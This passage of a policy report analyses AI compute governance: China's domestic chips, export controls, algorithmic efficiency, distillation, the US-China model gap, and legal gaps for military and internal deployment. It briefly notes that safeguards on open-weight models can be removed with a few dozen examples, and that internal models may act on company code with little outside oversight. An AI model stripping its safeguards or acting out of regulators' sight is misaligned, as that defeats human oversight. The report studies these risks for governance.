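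Huawei's Chinese rivals add some supply. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 800,000 for Huawei. Biren has disclosed that more than 10,000 of its chips are in use. Internet companies also design chips for their own use, which TrendForce expects to account for 23% of China's AI server market in 2026. Chips from different companies use different software and networks, so developers can spread separate jobs across them but can't easily combine them to train one model.

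Chinese suppliers have a large share of the market, but that share counts only what buyers managed to get, so they may not meet most of the demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up. Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Sellers rarely raise prices that sharply when their customers have enough, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the unmet demand.

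### Models trained and run on Chinese chips

Ascend chips are best at inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. Cunningham estimates that replacing one of Nvidia's GB300s takes three to five Ascend chips for inference and eight to ten for training.

DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend chips for inference on a large scale. On 1 December 2026 it published DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend 950 and Nvidia chips. Chu reports that, according to DeepSeek, the Ascend version already handles heavy user traffic for its V4.1-Flash model and each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip costing $20,000, Epoch's assumed price for the 950DT, would earn back its price in about seven weeks of constant use, before electricity, networking and other costs. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in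 Inner Mongolia, about half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output of that chip.

The first main stage of training, pre-training, builds a model from a huge body of text and uses most of the computing power. The second, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated every parameter, which takes more computing power than adjusting a small fraction of them, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The team's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), covers the wider DeepSeek-V4 family. This was a real advance on using the chips only to run finished models, but 1,000 chips is a small cluster, and somebody else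 had already done the pre-training.

Chinese companies have also pre-trained large models on domestic chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes a series of models with between 105 billion and over a trillion parameters, all trained on Ascend from start to finish. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and it learned from about 35 trillion tokens. The standard approximation is six operations for each active parameter and token:

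6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This is the EU's threshold for systemic risk and ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Denying China foreign chips can therefore no longer stop it from training a model of that size, but can still make the training slower and more expensive.

None of these was a frontier model. Cunningham rates LongCat as equal to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. DeepSeek tried to pre-train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia chips. It used Ascend for some of V4's training, though neither company has said for which stage. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and its closest Chinese competitors still did most of their training on Nvidia chips as of September 2026.

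That may change. DeepSeek is reportedly helping Huawei design future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*), and Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider frontier-class, in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 200 days on the 950DTs. The final run may also be only a fifth of the computing a developer needs, because the developer has to test designs and data first.

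### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Critics argue that the chip controls gave Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. While developers could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. When they no longer could, they became paying customers of Huawei and showed it what needed fixing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster chip development in China, but shows only that the two coincided. Clayton and colleagues provide stronger evidence, finding that Chinese firms spent more on research in response to the controls. Huang's argument is also reasonable, but he has an obvious interest in selling to China.

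Defenders of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. It set up a large state fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, before it was on the Entity List. China's ambition therefore came before the controls, but its progress might have been slower without them, since Nvidia still dominated the market years later.

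The defenders' other argument is that China remains short of computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's estimates support this, since three million H200s would have more than three times the raw computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. But the article overstates the gap when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's newer figures, a hundredfold increase would be equivalent to 88 million H100s, nearly four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

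Both sides can be right, because they are partly discussing different controls. Controls on chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, while controls on equipment and memory limit how much those manufacturers can make. As long as Huawei sells everything it produces, extra customers cannot immediately increase its output. But they can push up its prices, and the extra profit can pay for research and new factories.

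By the time Washington agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government had begun to promote domestic chips instead, ABC News reports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes H200 shipments as stuck in "regulatory limbo" at the time. Lifting the US controls would therefore probably not restore Nvidia's old share of the Chinese market. It is harder to tell whether Beijing would have turned against Nvidia without the controls. It tolerated Nvidia's dominance before 2022, but Chinese chips were worse then, and American supplies looked more secure.

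A better test would compare AI chips with products that the United States did not restrict. If Chinese manufacturers gained market share just as quickly in ordinary server processors or basic memory, Chinese industrial policy would explain most of the change. A sudden acceleration after October 2022 in AI chips alone would suggest that the controls were responsible.

Current sales don't show whether Chinese companies would choose Huawei's Ascend chips over Nvidia's in an open market, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict those sales. If companies kept buying Ascend chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's, the export controls would have helped to create a lasting competitor, but if they went back to Nvidia, Huawei's position would depend on continued protection. For training, at least, Epoch observes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and the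 demand for smuggled chips suggests the same.

### How the remaining leverage could shrink or persist

Suppose a country wants new chips each year with the computing power of 5 million H100s, but makes only the equivalent of 1 million and cannot import the rest. If each missing H100 equivalent would have been worth $20,000 more to the country than its price, A is 4 million × $20,000, or $80 billion a year.

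Three years later, the country's factories make 4 million units. If it still wants 5 million, the shortfall is 1 million and A falls to $20 billion. But foreign chips have improved, and the country's competitors now buy four times as much computing power. To keep up, it would need 20 million units, so the shortfall is 16 million. Computing power is more plentiful, so each unit is worth less, say $6,000, but A still comes to $96 billion.

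| | Wanted | Made at home | Shortfall | Value per missing unit | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 million | 1 million | 4 million | $20,000 | $80 billion |
| In three years, with the same needs | 5 million | 4 million | 1 million | $20,000 | $20 billion |
| In three years, keeping up with competitors | 20 million | 4 million | 16 million | $6,000 | $96 billion |

Other governments now ask the country to accept a limit on training that would cost it $40 billion a year, and promise to sell it chips as long as it complies. With no fine and an 80% chance of detection, the country complies only if A is more than $50 billion. It would therefore accept today and refuse in three years if its needs had not changed, but accept if it had to keep up with competitors.

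The country's purpose for the chips determines which of the two later cases is closer to the truth. A government that needs a particular military system or a model for its own offices needs a fairly fixed amount of computing power, and a refusal to sell has little effect once its own factories can supply that amount. A government that wants its companies to compete with the leading American developers needs more every year. China is still losing ground in that competition, since Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in raw speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a smaller starting gap of about four times in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, but he also expected it to widen.

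The example assumes that the country's government wants to import chips. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 suggests that it values a secure market for Huawei more than the extra computing power, at least when the chips on offer are no longer the best. A government that discourages companies from buying the chips already on offer is unlikely to accept a limit on training in exchange for more of them. Chipmaking machines might be a better offer because they would help China's own industry instead of competing with it. But once China had the machines, refusing to sell it chips would be less effective.

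## Building capable models with restricted computing

A developer that cannot get enough chips, from domestic factories or from abroad, can try to reduce the number it needs. It can use more efficient algorithms, spread a training run over several small clusters, start from a model that someone else has released, or train on a stronger model's answers. In the compliance condition, these methods mostly reduce A, the value of the access a violator would lose. Some also reduce p, because inspectors are less likely to find a small cluster than a large one.

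### More efficient algorithms

A more efficient algorithm lets a model learn more from each calculation. Many recent models, for example, use only a small part of their network for each piece of text. Developers also save computing by choosing better training data, using numbers with fewer digits, or better matching the model's size to the amount of training text. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

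*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty. Figures from Epoch AI help explain why the range is so wide. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

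| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

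The training figures are estimates, and Epoch labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative".

DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, scored well above it with about a fifth of the computing. The computing needed to match GPT-4's score therefore fell at least 2.5-fold a year. But Grok 3, which came out within a month of R1, used nearly 90 times as much computing for almost the same score. Comparing Grok 4 with Kimi K2.5 would suggest an 86-fold fall in less than seven months. Part of that difference must come from how efficiently the two companies worked, or how closely they trained for the kinds of test in the index. Estimates of yearly progress can therefore change several-fold depending on which models are compared.

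The estimates also measure different things. The lowest is close to the result of a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed for a language model to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. Higher estimates tend to use tests of coding and reasoning, skills that developers have improved quickly through post-training. They also tend to measure how fast latecomers match an existing score, and latecomers have the advantage of knowing which methods work. Reasoning models also do extra computing each time they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. A regulator who wants to know how soon other developers will reach a dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate, so the figure of 3 is probably too reassuring.

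Large training runs are still necessary. Not counting earlier experiments, training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about seven months on 760 H100s, the number at which the US rule on rented computing begins to apply.

### How quickly a training threshold goes out of date

If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of k is

t = log k ÷ log r

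A tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years at the lowest rate (log 10 ÷ log 3) and about 7 months at the highest.

| Fall in computing needed | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000-fold | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If the computing required fell 100-fold, a developer could build the same capability legally. If it fell 10,000-fold, to 10²² operations, a single H100 could do the training in about ten months. Barnett thinks that regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough for such training.

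GPT-4's training passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-4 with less than half that number. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but it must then monitor far more developers, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous.

### Training across separate clusters

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Low-communication methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the clusters average their changes. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that one such method, DiLoCo, worked as well as ordinary training on small models while communicating 500 times less.

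One data exchange for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, requires sending about two terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection. If a training step lasts 20 seconds, exchanging data after each one would leave the chips idle nearly all the time. Exchanging data only after every 500 steps, which take almost three hours, would add about 16% to the training time.

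The largest runs of this kind are still well below the frontier. In 2026 Lidin and colleagues described a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a twelfth of the computing for Kimi K2.5.

Distributed training requires at least as many chips in total as training at one site, and usually somewhat more, because it does not reduce the number of calculations. It helps a violator mainly by making no single site look important. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators to stay under the US limit, and lost no speed by dividing the work, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve weeks, compared with more than a year using only one of those sites.

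As one response, Barnett discusses limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the basic version of the method, each cluster needs enough memory to hold a complete copy of the model and its working data. At roughly 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Regulators could also monitor smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a competent violator might disguise it.

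### Starting from open-weight models

A developer that downloads an open-weight model skips pre-training, the most expensive stage, and can adapt the model at a small fraction of the original cost. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

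The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar delay for cyberattacks. It ran 70 tests of specific skills and judged that two leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Import AI (2026)). The Decoder reports that the institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

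Safeguards are easy to remove from open-weight models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites UK AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. This takes almost no computing, so it falls far below any training threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with their own duties only if the modification is significant.

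Gomes nevertheless opposes restricting open weights. Few countries have the chips to train large models, and those that lost access to open models would depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to unsupervised sources. He also notes that users can remove safeguards from closed models if the company sells a fine-tuning service. He proposes building safeguards into the chips instead. That might work for new chips from cooperative manufacturers, but it would do little about the millions already in use.

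Running an open model takes much less hardware than training one. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, so about 40 H100s can run one copy, far fewer than the 760 that need a licence. Serving the public takes more hardware. Within days of the release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). An analyst quoted in WPXI's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* said Moonshot was short of chips, but thought the main reason was that it had not foreseen K3's popularity.

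A developer that starts from open weights still has to do its own training to surpass the best released model, and it depends on other companies continuing to publish their weights.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The answers can include the steps for working through a problem, which often makes them more useful for training than ordinary text from the internet. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The current dispute is about developers who use a competitor's model without permission.

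In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026)). Anthropic later told US senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million between April and June, using about 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. These counts come from a competitor and don't measure how much the models improved.

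Even 28.8 million exchanges are a small amount of text for AI training. At 2,000 tokens each, they total about 58 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0. Distillation on this scale can improve post-training cheaply but cannot replace pre-training. It also requires a teacher model that is better than the student model, so it helps a developer catch up more than take the lead.

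The best evidence that distillation matters is a reported delay at Z.AI. The Business Times reports that the company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is one anonymous account, and large training runs are often late for other reasons.

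Existing export controls do little to prevent unauthorised distillation. BIS does not treat answering a foreigner's questions as an export, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that the controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would address it. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) wants Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List. In September several US agencies issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the government had listed no company for distillation.

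China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory by saying that distillation is a neutral technique which US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but its response does not address the allegation about fake accounts. An Entity List entry would restrict Chinese developers less than it seems to, because they already need licences for the most advanced US chips.

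So far, the companies have done most of the enforcement. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones.

### The gap between Chinese and US models

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model and finding out how long ago a US model first performed as well.

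| Comparison | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Index of many tests (Epoch AI) |
| Best open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Same index (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | Nine tests in five areas (CAISI) |
| Two Chinese open models and closed models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 70 tests of cyber skills (UK AISI) |

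Digital Today reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not strictly Chinese models with American ones, but most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

Companies release models only every few months, so a Chinese model rarely matches a US one exactly. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the measured lag depends on whether one counts from the last US model the Chinese one beat or the first it failed to beat. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scored above GPT-5 of August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, so it was either eight or five months behind.

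The kind of test matters even more. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it beat the leading US models in a public ranking of front-end coding, where people compare the websites and apps that models build. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its headline from results like this. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best US models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. A distilled model learns from another model's answers, and a model with safeguards gives few answers about hacking.

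Gaps measured in percentages are harder to interpret than gaps measured in months, because they do not show how long a Chinese developer would take to close them. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, but *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 9% for May. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

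### Why the capability gap is smaller than the computing gap

The difference in computing is much larger. Gomes cites 2025 data showing that about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was in the United States and about 15% was in China, a ratio of five to one. The ratio can be higher for individual training runs. OpenAI used an estimated 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5's score less than six months later.

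If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, an 11-fold saving should have taken about 2.2 years. At 60-fold a year, it would take about 7 months, which is much closer to what happened. Ordinary progress in algorithms is therefore unlikely to explain how quickly Moonshot caught up, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is far too high. Moonshot could also learn from published research and from knowing that such a model was possible. If Anthropic's accusation is true, Moonshot also benefited from using Claude.

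Each further improvement tends to require many times more computing, so even a large advantage in chips produces a modest lead in test scores. National totals of computing also overstate the US advantage in training, because US companies use much of their computing to serve customers. Chinese companies have also trained models on chips in other countries, which do not count towards China's total.

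tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities that China would have developed with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. They think the more important question is what the gap would become if US developers slowed down. The more China depends on US models, the more a US slowdown would slow China as well.

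Chinese developers have said fairly consistently that they are short of computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its late 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it had received less training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing and left little for research.

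The November 2026 rule may make the shortage worse. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until 2027. If those forecasts are right, the gap in months should widen during 2027, which would be good evidence that access to chips still matters.

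### How a limit on training could fail

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they wanted to in the future. The paper assumes a system much like Scher and colleagues' treaty, in which governments ban training above a threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective. It lists fifteen ways this could fail and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

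| Rating | Failures |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including models that improve by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
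| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The first group consists mostly of information. A government can collect chips and reopen talks about inspections, but it cannot make researchers forget an efficient algorithm. It also cannot easily prove to a rival that it has deleted a model, since ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to describe both models that could cause a disaster directly and models that could substantially help to build such models, for instance by automating AI research.

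The failures also make each other worse. If restrictions on research fail, algorithms improve and distributed training becomes easier, so the chips governments have lost track of become more dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference, which means finding every small cluster that can run it. Barnett thinks restrictions on research might work for a time because few people can advance the frontier and regulators could interview them regularly. The restrictions would be much less effective once AI systems did the research. Inspectors could also struggle to confirm that a state had no secret programme, although a government might find it hard to recruit top researchers for one unnoticed.

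Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends that governments act early by requiring chips to report their location, encouraging small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it, and keeping chipmaking concentrated through controls on equipment. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the case for acting early depends on the measures having small downsides. Location checks probably do. The downsides of equipment controls are less certain, because China has responded to US controls by restricting minerals and investing in its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, chipmaking will become less concentrated, which is one of the failures Barnett lists.

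### Efficiency and the size of a lead

A better algorithm helps developers with many chips as well as those with few. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished two effects of greater efficiency: more developers can afford to build a given model, and all of them can build a better model with the chips they already have. If a US company has ten times as much computing as a Chinese one and both become three times as efficient, the US company still has ten times as much effective computing.

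The formula for thresholds also gives the length of the larger company's lead. If the two companies use the same methods, the one with a tenth of the computing reaches each capability about 2.1 years later when the computing needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, and about 7 months later when it falls 60-fold. The lead never disappears in this example, but the smaller company eventually gets every capability the larger one had. The delay would shorten if the smaller company's own supply of chips grew.

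Export controls can therefore preserve a lead even when they cannot keep rivals from gaining a capability. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe US developers as relying on plentiful chips and Chinese developers as relying on efficiency. US developers can also read the papers that Chinese companies publish and apply the same methods to far more chips. The leading US companies reveal much less about their own methods, which may also help to preserve the lead.

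A lead is useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival's military, or wants time to prepare defences before a dangerous capability spreads. It is much less useful for enforcing a permanent limit on what anyone may build. If US developers obeyed such a limit and Chinese developers did not, the lead would last only until the Chinese developers reached the limit.

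## Governments and companies that control their own supply

Some organisations that build or run AI can supply more of their own needs than others. The table compares five cases as of late 2026. "At home" means in the organisation's own country.

| Organisation | Chip design | Fabrication and memory | Data centres | Models | Tools that still reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns | Buys abroad | Owns | Owns | Audits and fines, in the US and EU |
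| Moonshot | Buys mostly abroad | Buys mostly abroad | Rents at home and abroad | Owns | Export controls, including those on rented chips |
| Huawei with DeepSeek | Owns, but DeepSeek also buys abroad | Buys at home, with some foreign memory | Owns | Owns | Export controls on memory and chipmaking equipment |
| US Department of Defense | Buys at home | Buys abroad, through US suppliers | Owns, and rents at home | Buys at home | Almost none from outside the government |
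| Small group with an open-weight model | Buys or rents a few dozen chips | The same | Rents, or owns a few servers | Downloads for free | Almost none, apart from cloud companies' customer checks |

Dependence on a supplier helps enforcement only if the government that controls the supply also wants to enforce the rule. Google depends on foreign factories more than Huawei does, but this gives Washington little power over Google. US export rules cover chips that leave the United States or move between other countries, not chips shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Texas. Taiwan could stop such a shipment, but it has no obvious reason to enforce American AI rules against an American company.

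Export controls work better against Moonshot, because the US rule on rented computing covers the foreign data centres it uses. Huawei and DeepSeek could keep running what they have if every foreign seller refused them, though they would struggle to expand. If rivals double their computing every year, a developer that starts with the same amount and can't add chips will have half as much as they do after one year and an eighth as much after three.

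### Governments as developers

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) cites Article 2(3) for this exemption, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the Act also does not affect member states' own powers over security. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on who builds it, so it covers a private contractor working only for an army. The Act applies if a police force later uses the same system for ordinary policing. A company that sells one model to both hospitals and a defence ministry must still follow the Act for its civilian product.

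Schwab and colleagues found similar exemptions in many of the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. Their survey excluded military rules because governments often do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether such rules exist.

The United States has no general AI law, so its military exemptions are scattered across separate laws and policies. California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer therefore need not assess the dangers of lawful federal use of its model. In April 2025 the White House budget office set rules for how federal agencies use AI, but exempted national-security systems. The Pentagon writes its own rules and can change them. A directive it revised in 2023 required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons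 before development and again before use, but let the deputy secretary waive the review in an emergency.

Penalties also work poorly inside a government. A fine on a defence ministry moves public money from one account to another, and a government is unlikely to deny chips to a programme it has chosen to fund. However, in 1992 Congress let American states fine federal sites for mishandling hazardous waste, and Washington State has since fined the Department of Energy over the Hanford nuclear site. A legislature could write a similar law for AI, but inspectors would need security clearances to find violations.

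A legislature can also stop funding a government project. In 2003 Congress ended the funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. But parts of it continued under the classified intelligence budget, which few members of Congress could examine closely.

Foreign governments have even less access. Barnett points out that states may keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them, or stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. For a state programme, outsiders can still change only one term in the compliance condition much, A, and a state with its own suppliers has already reduced A.

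### Models that a company keeps to itself

A large company working in its own country also avoids most export controls. Its government has to rely on domestic law, and many AI rules apply only once a developer releases a model.

Developers often use a model for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and cites METR's finding that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

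AI models can be more dangerous inside the company that develops them than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Developers may also let internal models change the company's code or start training runs, which they would not allow a customer's chatbot to do. When a public model misbehaves, its users and competitors may notice, but a regulator is unlikely to hear about an internal model's misbehavior unless somebody in the company reports it.

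A developer could in principle keep its best model private and earn money from inventions made with it. Barring that model from a market would then achieve nothing, although a government could still bar the company's other products.

The table shows how far the main laws cover purely internal use. It also includes one bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law or bill | Covers internal use? | What the government receives | Main gap |
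|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, but untested | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, for large developers | A summary of internal risk assessments, normally every three months | No definition of "extensive" internal use |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | The same, plus registration every two years | Developers register themselves but not their models |
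| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Yes, for large developers | The same summaries, plus yearly independent audits | No audits until 2028 |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | No | Nothing about internal models | Only services for the public count |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US federal bill) | Partly | Code, data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant models applies only to release |

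Whether the EU's AI Act covers models that developers use internally depends on how courts read a few definitions. The Act applies when a developer puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, a model inside such a system counts as on the market. Pistillo concludes that the Act could therefore cover most internal use, because a model needs to be part of a larger system before it can do much work.

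But under the same recital, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems built only for scientific research. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that helps design its next model. Kwon and Casper think the claim should fail, since the purpose is to develop a commercial product. A US developer could also keep the model away from its European staff, although Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply if those staff used the model's output.

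The American state laws mention internal use but leave much of the judgement to developers. Under SB 53, a developer must review its safety measures before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively", which could mean many users, many hours or access to important systems. The developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, so it could make a small change every day for two months and treat each one as too minor to report.

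*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risk while giving the state power to check their claims. Kwon and Casper found little evidence of that power for internal models, since the state receives summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, partly fills this gap. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers. Clark Hill explains that these audits start in January 2028 and must also assess the developer's internal controls.

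These state laws may not last. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

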